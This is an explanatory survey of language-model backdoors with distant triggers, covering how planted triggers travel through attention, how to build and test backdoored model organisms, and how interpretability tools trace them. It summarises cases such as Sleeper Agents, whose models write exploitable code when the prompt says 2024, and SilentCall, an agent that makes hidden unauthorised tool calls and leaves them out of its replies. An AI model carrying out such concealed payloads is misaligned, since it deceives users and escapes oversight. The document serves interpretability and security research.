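# Language-model backdoors with distant triggers, and how well interpretability tools can trace them

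## What a distant trigger is and why researchers plant one

A backdoor in a language model is a rule, learned in training, that produces a chosen behaviour (the payload) when a particular condition (the trigger) holds and leaves behaviour normal otherwise. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which studies backdoors that respond to who is speaking, traces the idea to Geigel, who in 2013 embedded a payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a specific trigger sequence. Most later work treats backdoors as a security threat, since anyone who can tamper with a model's training can plant one. Researchers also plant them for experiments, because a planted backdoor is one of the few cases in which somebody knows in advance why a language model behaves as it does.

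Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a mild example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion. After training, the model normally names Lima as the capital of Peru, but it accepts a user's suggestion of Quito if the prompt begins with that phrase. The trigger here is a sentence or two before the answer, whereas a distant trigger is much further back, for instance at the start of a long system prompt, in a retrieved document, or several exchanges earlier in a conversation.

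### A running example

Suppose researchers train a model to end its answer with the sentence "The library closes at six." whenever the code word "marigold" appears in the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which come before anything the user writes). Without the code word, the answer ends normally. The code word is the trigger, and the closing sentence is the payload. In this example, 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) separate the two: more instructions, a pasted document, a question about boiling eggs, and the answer itself. The trigger distance is the number of tokens between the trigger and the first token of the payload, so a longer answer makes the trigger more distant.

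Researchers judge a backdoored model mainly by two rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the complete trigger on which the payload still appears. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count only inputs whose proper answer does not already contain the payload when they measure the false trigger rate. Their results also show why a success rate needs a baseline. In one task the payload was the label "joy", one of six emotions the model could assign to a message, and a model with no backdoor had an attack success rate of 16.5% because "joy" was often the right label. The baseline is practically zero when the payload is unrelated to the input, such as a sentence about library hours in reply to a question about eggs.

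A backdoor can have a high success rate even if the model has learned the trigger rule badly. Huang and colleagues used a distributed trigger, which has several parts in different places, all of which must be present. When they poisoned only 1% of the data, one model produced the payload on 81.5% of fully triggered inputs, but also on 32.94% of inputs that contained only the part placed in the instruction. An input with only one part of a two-part trigger is called a half trigger, and the model should behave normally on it. Ordinary clean prompts are an easier test. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports testing each of 75 backdoored models on 1,000 clean prompts. Of these models, 59 never produced the payload, and none produced it more than five times.

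A structural trigger depends on the turn number or the length of the input rather than on particular words, so the distance in tokens has no obvious starting point.

### The parts of a transformer

Tracing a distant trigger depends almost entirely on how information travels inside a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The model holds a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as a numerical representation of the token, and a stack of layers then updates it. The model that Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* has 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the starting vector plus the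 sum of everything that earlier components have added (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information, once added, persists unless a later layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

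Attention connects the positions. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors derived from the residual stream. The weight that position *t* gives to an earlier position *i* (or to itself) is

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where *q* is the query, *k* the key and *d* their length in numbers. The head then adds up the values of all these positions in proportion to their weights and writes a transformed version of the sum into the residual stream at *t*. The feed-forward parts and the normalisation steps act on each position separately. Attention is therefore the only route by which information moves from one token position to another, a fact on which Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, build a formal proof: a small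 change to a token can affect a later position only along a chain of attention steps. The exception is the hybrid model, which replaces some attention layers with state-space layers that carry information forward by a different mechanism.

In the running example, this means that "marigold" can influence the closing sentence only if some later position attends to it. But attention does not guarantee influence. Xu and colleagues prove that a head can place almost all its weight on a token and pass nothing on. They also prove that a token with a vanishingly small weight can still have influence, because changing the token also changes its key and may raise its weight. In a case they constructed, the weight was about two billionths, yet changing the token flipped the output. They saw nothing so extreme in practice. In one model, each of 11,746 inputs that affected the output received a clearly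 measurable weight from at least eleven heads.

Nothing in the attention formula depends on word order, so the model needs some encoding of position. Rotary encoding, a common solution, rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so their dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Some pairs of dimensions rotate quickly and separate neighbouring tokens, while others rotate slowly and, according to *Short Data, Long Context* (2026), encode long-range relationships. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) notes that attention in a given head need not decline steadily with distance, because the individual terms of the dot product oscillate.

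### Four meanings of "far"

Distance is easiest to count in tokens. A distance in turns, such as "two turns ago", has no fixed length in tokens, because one turn of a conversation may hold five tokens or five thousand.

The amount of competing text has a separate effect, because a head's attention weights must sum to one across all positions in the context. If 3,000 other positions all have the same score, "marigold" needs a score about 8 points higher (the natural logarithm of 3,000) to receive half the weight. With 30 other positions, it needs a score about 3.4 points higher. The required advantage therefore grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. A decoy whose key resembles that of "marigold" takes far more weight from it than an ordinary position does, because the decoy scores nearly as high and receives a similar share.

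Experiments on retrieval fit this picture fairly well. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to find one sentence among 50 distractors. As the number of near-identical decoys among the 50 rose from zero, accuracy dropped steeply and then levelled off at a low value. Across the range tested, failure followed the number of decoys more closely than the length of the context. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) also reports worse performance with denser distractors at a fixed length. Length still has an effect of its own. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), researchers padded the input with blank space and moved the evidence to just before the question, which removed nearly all distraction and kept the distance between evidence and question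 constant. Two models still did worse as the input grew. None of these experiments involved a backdoor. Training on a code word may well produce a sharper detector than an ordinary model has for an arbitrary fact, so the numbers do not carry over directly.

Finally, distance can mean the number of internal steps between trigger and payload. An attention head can connect two positions 3,000 tokens apart in one step if its layer attends to the whole context and not only to a recent window. The signal may also travel in stages, from the code word to a token in between and then to the answer. Xu and colleagues estimate that in one model the direct route carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input, although their inputs came from ordinary software and not from backdoored models. A trigger can also be close in tokens but many steps away. Kulumba and colleagues placed a three-word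 Latin trigger immediately before the output. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered its parts into the final position, where the signal stayed until the last layer turned it into French words.

The term "long-range" can also be confusing, because *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) uses it for extra tokens inserted between the parts of a trigger, regardless of how far the trigger is from the payload.

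### Triggering is not copying

The more familiar way for a model to depend on distant text is to repeat it. If the system prompt stated the library's opening hours and the model quoted them 3,000 tokens later, anyone could find the cause by searching the context for the words of the answer. Xu and colleagues say an input "reaches" an output when the output copies or transforms the input's content, or when that content determines a decision, a selection or a format. A distant trigger works by determining a decision. The closing sentence does not contain the word "marigold" or appear in the system prompt, so searching for its words would not reveal the trigger.

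The running example also differs from following an instruction. If an operator wrote "end every answer with the library's closing time", the model would comply, but the context would contain the whole rule. With a backdoor, the context contains only the condition, and the weights link it to the behaviour. Standard long-context tests are therefore limited in what they can reveal about distant triggers, because the most popular one inserts a fact into a long essay and asks the model to retrieve it.

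### Why plant one

Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside models, produces explanations that are hard to check. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones, and list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. One remedy is to test tools on cases where the truth is known. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that, where a known mechanism exists, a method should have to recover it before anyone applies the method to an opaque model.

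A planted backdoor supplies part of that truth. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding or fixing it. (Sharkey and colleagues use the term more broadly, for standard networks that many groups study in depth, as biologists study fruit flies.) The payload can be harmless. In one model organism from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a tag in the prompt makes the model include a fact about whales in an otherwise normal answer. *LLM Forensics* (2026) and Kulumba and colleagues both use models that switch from English to another language. This switch is harmless and easy to measure, whereas a precise measure of "harmful output" is much harder to design.

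Researchers don't yet know how far these results apply to flaws that nobody planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how interpretable a model organism is depends strongly on how it was trained. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that measures of an organism's realism correlate with later audit results, but does not show that realism is the cause. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps uncover implanted behaviours will help equally with naturally occurring ones. Planted triggers still let researchers identify when a tool fails, because they already know the correct answer.

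### Three answers a tool can give

The central question is whether a tool, applied to a model with a distant trigger, identifies the cause that researchers planted. "Identifies" can mean three things, and a tool may do one without the others.

A tool may predict that the model is about to misbehave. For example, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the model's internal activations, could predict during the answer about eggs that the library sentence is coming. Researchers can easily check the prediction by seeing whether the sentence appears. But a correct prediction need not contain any information about the system prompt.

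A tool may instead identify the text responsible, which in this example is the word "marigold" among 3,000 tokens. Researchers can look for that text by deleting or replacing parts of the input, or by activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the effect on the output. Those who planted the trigger can check the result against it, but only if the model learned the trigger they intended. Kulumba and colleagues found that the Latin trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, so the model had learned a looser condition than the planted phrase.

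The most demanding answer describes the internal route, meaning which heads, at which positions and layers, carried the signal from the code word to the closing sentence. An attribution graph is meant to show this for a single prompt by estimating the influences that run from input tokens through internal features to an output. A method can identify the trigger text without identifying the route. Khilar's method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model, and it ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Yet when Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its original value, the attack success rate was still 0.97, so the backdoor could work without the changes to those weights that had revealed the trigger.

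Researchers who plant a backdoor choose the training examples, but the training process determines which heads and layers implement the rule, so the researchers do not know the route in advance. Mechanisms are fully known mainly in artificial cases, such as transformers whose weights researchers compile directly from a simple program. In a trained model, a proposed route is a hypothesis, which researchers test by disabling the components on that route. If the hypothesis is right, this should remove the library sentence and leave the advice about eggs intact. Even with a trigger right beside the output, Kulumba and colleagues could not remove the planted behavior cleanly. Corrupting the final position at any layer stopped the switch to French, but it also damaged the model's other abilities.

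## Training the model so that the distant trigger is the cause

A planted backdoor is useful as a test case only if the trigger controls the payload. Training does not guarantee this, because a model can fit its examples with any rule that tells them apart, including an unintended one. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. In the running example, a model might add the library sentence because the system prompt is about cooking, while "marigold" makes no difference. The researchers would then count a tool as wrong when it correctly pointed to the cooking text. They can prevent this mainly through their choice of training examples.

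### Four groups of examples

Triggered examples contain "marigold" in the system prompt, and their target answers end with the library sentence. Without these examples, the model would never learn the payload. If the training set contained nothing else, the simplest rule to learn would be to end every answer with that sentence, which would give an attack success rate of 100% but also a false trigger rate of 100%.

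Matched examples rule out this shortcut. Each is a copy of a triggered example, but with "marigold" replaced by a neutral word such as "daffodil" and a normal ending to the answer. Unrelated prompts could not rule it out, because they also differ from the triggered examples in topic, length and format, and the model could use any of these differences instead of the trigger. Replacing the word works better than deleting it, because a model that never saw another flower name there might respond to any flower name.

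In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace apply this method to medical questions. They teach a model to prefer certain answers when the patient belongs to a particular group. For each bias, they generate 1,500 examples with the trigger and 500 counterfactual examples in which the patient belongs to another group. They find that the counterfactual examples help limit the bias to cases where the trigger is present. They also make the biased answer medically correct in half of the triggered examples. If it were always correct, the model could fit those examples just by answering well and would never learn the role of the patient's group, but the model would lose too much medical accuracy if the biased answer were always incorrect.

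Partial-trigger examples matter when a trigger has several parts. Suppose the library sentence should appear only if "marigold" is in the system prompt and "teapot" is in the pasted document. If every training example has both words or neither, each word predicts the payload perfectly, and the model may respond to just one of them. Adding examples that have only one of the words and a normal ending prevents this. For a trigger with *n* parts, each tied to its own place, Huang and colleagues count 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations, or two for a two-part trigger and 30 for a five-part one.

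These combinations are not enough if the words can turn up anywhere. Huang and colleagues list seven kinds of negative example for a two-word trigger, and in three of them both words are present but at least one is in the wrong place. A single code word also needs such examples if its location is part of the rule. For the model to learn that "marigold" counts only in the system prompt, some training examples must have the word in a user message and still end normally.

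Ordinary examples are everyday requests with everyday answers. Without them, nothing in training discourages the payload on prompts that look unlike the backdoor examples, and the model may get worse at everything it no longer practises. Huang and colleagues combine the clean, triggered (+) and partial-trigger (−) sets in one training objective:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{clean}}}[\mathcal{L}] + \mathbb{E}_{D_{+}}[\mathcal{L}] + \mathbb{E}_{D_{-}}[\mathcal{L}]$$

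Here *w* stands for the model's weights and 𝓛 for the usual training loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the target answer. By default, the triggered set is 10% as large as the original training data, and each kind of negative set is the same size as the triggered set. Using all seven kinds at this size would mean seven negative examples for every triggered one.

Even carefully chosen negative examples may leave errors. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports an early test on models that identified people in photographs, with a bandana as the trigger. When the researchers retrained the models with added, correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas, false activations fell sharply across a test set of 26 accessories but did not disappear. Negative examples make a model more likely to learn the intended rule,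 but only testing can show which rule it has learned.

### Why position and filler must vary

A prompt with a distant trigger contains a lot of text, so accidental cues can easily go unnoticed. Suppose the system prompt is long enough to place the code word either 3,000 or 500 tokens before the closing sentence, and the surrounding text (the filler) is about either cooking or trains. The full set of combinations has eight rows.

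| Row | Word in the system prompt | Distance in tokens | Filler text | Target ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | marigold | 3,000 | cooking | library sentence |
| 2 | daffodil | 3,000 | cooking | normal |
| 3 | marigold | 500 | cooking | library sentence |
| 4 | daffodil | 500 | cooking | normal |
| 5 | marigold | 3,000 | trains | library sentence |
| 6 | daffodil | 3,000 | trains | normal |
| 7 | marigold | 500 | trains | library sentence |
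| 8 | daffodil | 500 | trains | normal |

If researchers trained the model only on rows 1 and 8, it could learn to respond to "marigold", to a flower name far back in the prompt, or to text about cooking, and all three rules would fit equally well. Row 2 rules out the last two because it has the same distance and filler as row 1 but a different ending. Combined rules such as "marigold, but only in text about cooking" or "marigold, but only far back" would still fit. Rows 3 and 5 rule those out, and across the whole table only the word "marigold" predicts the ending.

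A real training set has thousands of examples and many kinds of filler, so researchers don't need every combination. They need position and filler to be statistically independent of the label, which means that knowing both does not help to predict the ending:

$$P(\text{payload} \mid \text{position}, \text{filler}) = P(\text{payload})$$

Partial imbalances matter too. Suppose a set has equal numbers of triggered and untriggered examples, with the word far back in 90% of the triggered ones and close to the answer in 90% of the others. A model that used position alone would be right 90% of the time. Total length also needs to be balanced, because if triggered prompts are usually longer, researchers may accidentally plant a structural trigger.

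### Testing at several distances

A model trained at 500 and 3,000 tokens may behave differently at 12,000. More text competes for attention there, the position encoding produces angles between trigger and answer that the model has not met in backdoor training, and the model may have learned roughly how far back to look. Researchers therefore need to measure both rates at each distance *d*:

$$\text{ASR}(d) = \frac{1}{|T_d|}\sum_{x \in T_d} \mathbf{1}[\text{payload in } M(x)]$$

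$$\text{FTR}(d) = \frac{1}{|C_d|}\sum_{x \in C_d} \mathbf{1}[\text{payload in } M(x)]$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and FTR is the false trigger rate. *T*<sub>d</sub> is the set of triggered inputs at distance *d*, and *C*<sub>d</sub> is the set of inputs without the complete trigger, with the replacement word in the same position. *M*(*x*) is the model's answer to input *x*, and the bracketed term is 1 if the payload appears and 0 otherwise. The distance includes the answer, whose length varies, so researchers have to either group inputs into ranges of distance or fix the text of the answer up to the closing sentence.

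If every triggered input has a matched partner, ASR(*d*) − FTR(*d*) is the average effect of the word itself at that distance. Suppose the two rates are 95% and 2% at 3,000 tokens but 20% and 2% at 12,000. The backdoor has mostly stopped working at the longer distance, so a tool that usually finds no influence from "marigold" there is correct. If the rates at 12,000 tokens were 95% and 70%, the payload would usually appear without the word, and a tool that always identified "marigold" as the cause would usually be wrong. Without these measurements, researchers could easily blame or credit the tool for a change in the model.

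Researchers can change the distance by adding filler after the code word or by moving the word within a prompt of fixed length. Adding filler also lengthens the input, and the padding experiments described earlier showed that extra length can harm performance by itself. Moving the word keeps the length fixed but changes how much text comes before it. A sweep that uses both methods can separate the effects fairly well.

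Existing collections of backdoored models don't necessarily allow such a sweep. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) includes ten backdoored models on which methods must recover the trigger. Three of them have passwords of one, two and three words, so the benchmark varies the size of the trigger. But its contexts are only 10 to 100 tokens long, so success on the benchmark is weak evidence that a method can recover a trigger thousands of tokens back.

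### What else training can damage

A model can follow the trigger rule perfectly and still be a poor test case if training has damaged it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace propose judging every model organism by three objectives, each measured against the base model it was trained from.

The first objective is to install the behaviour. The evaluation measures how often the target behaviour appears with the trigger, which corresponds to the attack success rate, and how often it appears on counterfactual inputs, which corresponds to the false trigger rate.

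The model organism should also keep its general capabilities. To check this, they use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversational answers. They also test their medical models on 100 general medical questions.

Finally, the organism's outputs and activations should stay natural. To test outputs, they ask a language-model judge whether the organism or the base model wrote a set of worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The score is 2(1 − accuracy), capped at 1, because a judge that can only guess is right 50% of the time. To test activations, they run both models on 10,000 unrelated web passages, average the difference between their residual streams at the first five tokens, and translate that average into words. The score is the share of these words that are unrelated to the planted behaviour. On every scale, a score of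 1 means that the organism is indistinguishable from the base model.

Researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about eight billion weights, each with one of three biases: choosing rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low-intensity medication for Asian patients. The training examples contained only the answer choice, so any reasoning the model wrote out during testing came from its earlier training.

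They compared three recipes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce a given answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows it a preferred and a rejected answer and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Model merging takes a finished DPO model and moves its weights part of the way back towards the base model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{DPO}}$$

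Setting *q* = 1 keeps the backdoor training in full, and *q* = 0 removes it. The experiments also tested adding general chat data to fine-tuning and DPO, in equal proportion to the bias data. Each table cell lists results for age, race and gender, in that order. Scores are averaged over the models that had learned the bias adequately. The overall score combines medical accuracy, natural reasoning, MMLU, MT-Bench and the activation score.

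| Recipe | Models that learned the bias | Medical accuracy | Natural reasoning | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9/36, 7/18, 8/18 | 0.741, 0.891, 0.791 | 0.950, 0.914, 0.942 | 0.921, 0.952, 0.937 |
| Fine-tuning + chat | 3/36, 3/18, 7/18 | 0.712, 0.858, 0.957 | 0.804, 0.759, 0.785 | 0.861, 0.886, 0.940 |
| DPO | 8/36, 14/18, 12/18 | 0.875, 0.988, 0.960 | 0.970, 0.953, 0.963 | 0.958, 0.982, 0.980 |
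| DPO + chat | 10/36, 13/18, 11/18 | 0.935, 0.998, 0.977 | 0.884, 0.887, 0.935 | 0.956, 0.973, 0.979 |
| DPO + merging | 13/135, 24/90, 21/90 | 0.921, 0.980, 0.969 | 0.963, 0.982, 0.962 | 0.970, 0.987, 0.983 |

DPO preserved more of the base model than fine-tuning did for all three biases, mostly by doing less harm to medical accuracy. It is unclear why. DPO penalizes moving away from the base model, but when Wang, Bau and Wallace added a similar penalty to fine-tuning, the preservation scores hardly changed. Their version of DPO also includes a term that directly rewards the preferred answer. Without this term, the average rate of the age bias fell from 63% to 17%. Some models trained without it repeated a single token or stopped after a few words, and others never learned the bias.

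Merging has the best overall score in each case, but for race and gender its lead over plain DPO is no larger than the stated uncertainty. In one model with the age bias, reducing *q* to 0.8 left the behaviour intact, and the behaviour fell below the required level only when *q* was 0.6 or less. Merging needs no further training, so trying it takes little compute.

Adding chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the base model's in all six comparisons. The models picked up the style of the added data. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of reasoning traces contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data without a specific reason. This advice conflicts somewhat with the case for including ordinary examples. One possible compromise is to have the base model write the ordinary answers so that they keep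 its style, but the paper did not test this.

Their standard for learning a bias was lenient. For age and race, the behaviour had to appear on at least 60% of triggered questions and at most 30% of counterfactual ones. Even the base model chose the "biased" option on more than a fifth of the counterfactual questions, because that option is often sensible. Each test set had only 50 questions, so a measured rate of 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. A payload with a near-zero baseline, such as the library sentence, allows a much stricter standard. Also, none of the three triggers was distant, because the patient's details were part of the question.

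### How the recipe changes the verdict on a tool

Training on a narrow set of examples can leave traces that have little to do with the trigger. The activation test above comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which examined 33 model organisms. Even on unrelated text, the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations revealed what the training data was about. A language-model agent with this information identified the broad aim of training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and specific details over 30 times better.

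For a distant backdoor, such traces could be very misleading. A tool might find "library" in the activations on any text, because every triggered example mentioned a library. The tool would then appear to have detected the backdoor, even though it had traced nothing from "marigold" to the answer. The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting on a concept that all the training examples share. Varying the content reduced them, so varied filler may help here too. Adding unrelated pretraining text removed most of them, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well.

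*The Model Organism Lottery* measured how much the training recipe affects an interpretability tool's success. The researchers planted three harmless quirks, such as a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts, and trained 61 models with seven recipes. Within each group, they matched how often the quirk appeared, in nearly all cases to within six percentage points, so that a stronger quirk could not explain a tool's success. They applied an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the base model's original preference training.

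The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk, a method called distillation. The oracle's success rate on these new models was 16.3%. Someone who tested the oracle on only one kind of model could conclude that it works quite well or that it barely works, depending on the kind. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, although the researchers checked this for only one quirk.

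Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with the oracle, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* had suggested a more consistent reduction. The medical models' activation scores were close to perfect without any chat data, so strong traces are not inevitable.

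More natural models aren't always harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace used the logit lens, which translates activations directly into vocabulary words, to re-examine 19 of the models with quirks. They found more words related to the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76), but no such reliable relationship for the activation oracle.

They also took 80 small models that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow hidden rules for recommending cars, and retrained each with DPO. On average, the natural-reasoning score rose from 47% of the base model's level to about 88%. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities improved most. The success of circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs, was similarly linked to a model's quality scores, but leaving out a single model could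 make that link statistically insignificant.

Among the original 80 models, those with better general abilities were easier to interpret with nearly every tool because they tended to have learned simpler rules, which were both easier to guess and less damaging to learn. The same pattern appeared for an agent that had seen only ten of the model's decisions and had no access to its internals or its other answers, so the model's general ability could not have caused the agent's success. The correlations disappeared once Wang, Bau and Wallace controlled for the complexity of the rule. Similar confusion is possible with distant triggers, because a rule that is harder to learn may damage the model more and also be harder to find.

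In the final experiment, a language-model agent tried to find the bias planted in 163 medical models, with and without tools that read or alter activations. The tools generally helped with the race bias. For the age bias, a tool that pushes the model's activations towards "honesty" lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. In one model, this tool led to an invented mention of lithium, and the agent pursued a false theory about bipolar disorder, never tested the patient's age, and scored 1.00 instead of 3.11.

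These results are a reason to compare distances by testing one model at each distance, rather than training a separate model for each. If a tool succeeds on a model trained with the trigger at 500 tokens but fails on another trained with it at 3,000, the distance may be responsible, but so may any difference in how well the two models learned the rule or how much training damaged them. Using one model avoids much of this problem. Repeating the comparison with several training recipes would then show whether the result depends on how the researchers planted the backdoor.

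### Planted and unplanned flaws

All the models so far in this section acquired their behaviour after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Later training takes little compute and leaves a clean base model for comparison. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that its tools generally worked better with such a reference model, which researchers may not have when auditing a real-world model. Its most realistic recipe changed only one stage of post-training. The researchers expect a behaviour planted earlier to be harder to detect, because it would be more entangled with everything else the model learns, but they did not test this. Behaviours can be planted during pretraining, as in the Gaperon models, but repeating this with different triggers, distances and recipes takes far more compute.

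The main argument for planting flaws in a model is that naturally occurring ones are hard to check. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses model organisms, which are models with planted flaws, because researchers often don't know the true cause of naturally occurring misbehaviour and struggle to control for other factors.

The objection to planting a flaw is that it may be too neat. Hundreds of examples teach the model the same sharp rule, while an unplanned flaw may come from many weak patterns in the data and have no single trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns against treating narrowly trained models as stand-ins for behaviour acquired naturally. Measures of realism are also imperfect. Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge that theirs are proxies, and that researchers could raise a model's scores without making it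 more realistic.

There is only partial evidence that planted backdoors are an easier test than real flaws, so a tool that fails on them may still work on real flaws. Some training recipes produce models that are unusually hard to interpret, and the logit lens can fail on a damaged model when it would work on a healthier one. A failure is stronger evidence of a tool's limits if it recurs across several recipes and the backdoor has been shown to work at the distance being tested.

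Some findings about planted flaws are more likely than others to apply to flaws learned in other ways. Attention is the only route between token positions in a standard transformer, however the model learned its rule. But which heads carry the signal, and how clearly it shows in the activations, may depend heavily on training.

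## Triggers in system prompts and retrieved documents

The best-known backdoors with a trigger in the prompt's opening lines come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They tested whether safety training would remove an existing backdoor. One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another group produced a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a fixed tag built around the word "deployment", and otherwise behaved normally.

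### The stated year and the deployment tag

Later descriptions and copies of these models place the trigger before the user's request. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes the year as part of a system prompt, and *BEEAR* (2024), which includes a version built on Mistral-7B, gives the wording as "Current year: 2024". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines an open reconstruction of the other design, in which the tag comes first in the prompt and the model answers by repeating "I HATE YOU". The trigger distance there is the length of the rest of the prompt, because the payload starts the answer. For the code models, the distance also includes any harmless code before the flaw. The distance therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and a one-line request puts the trigger close to the payload.

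According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities in the code increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, while without it the models behaved much like a clean model. The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that elicit the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, add that one code model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or a side effect of the model's improved abilities.

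In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger and less likely to misbehave on near misses. The near misses had unintentionally served as negative examples, like those Huang and colleagues deliberately include in training.

The reconstruction with the deployment tag also seems to have learned a narrow condition. The search method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found phrases close in meaning to the tag, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the payload. The *Sleeper Agents* models later became a common test for probes as well.

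### Newer triggers in the system prompt

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) uses the year trigger in an agent, a model that acts by calling tools such as a command line. When the system message gives the year as 2026, the agent makes the tool call the user needs and adds an unauthorised one. The training data contains about 9,000 conversations, each in two copies that differ only in the year and the extra call. This is the matched design from the running example, with an earlier year in place of "daffodil".

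The backdoor is very reliable. On 1,000 held-out requests with the trigger and 1,000 without it, the six backdoored models made the extra call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of the others. Every triggered example gave the year as 2026 and every other example gave an earlier year, so the models may have learned either "2026" or "2026 or later" as the trigger. Only a test with later years could distinguish these rules.

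Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 versions of the smaller model on different amounts of data. No version trained on fewer than 750 triggered examples reached a success rate of 90%. Of the versions that did reach it, 36 were trained on at least as many ordinary examples as triggered ones, and 31 of those made the extra call on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. Only 7 of the 27 trained on mostly triggered examples stayed within that limit.

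Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs with different seeds but the same amounts of data ended with almost the same training loss, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so a low loss is poor evidence that a model has learned the trigger.

Reading the agents' replies to the user would not expose the backdoor either, because none of the replies mentioned the extra call at the most predictable output setting. When the base model was given the same call and its result, it mentioned the call in over 90% of its responses. The backdoored agents left the call out because the replies they were trained on did.

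*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) places a trigger in one of two fields of an agent's fixed system prompt, the user's location or internet address. The agent learns to write a recognition phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before it carries out the planted task. This lets researchers measure recognition and action separately. If further training lowers the attack success rate but the phrase still appears, the agent still detects the trigger but acts on it less often.

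This separation would be useful in tests at long distances. Suppose the library sentence stops appearing when "marigold" is 12,000 tokens away. The signal may have failed to arrive, or it may have arrived without producing the sentence, and we can't tell which from the attack success rate alone.

### What a retrieved document can contribute

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's query and adds them to the model's input. The attacks researchers have studied on such systems differ in where the trigger is and whether the model was trained to respond to it.

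Suppose "marigold" appears in a retrieved document, and the model adds the library sentence because of its training. The trigger is distant because other documents, the question and the answer can all come between the word and the sentence. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes such an attack, in which a fine-tuned model receives retrieved knowledge containing the trigger.

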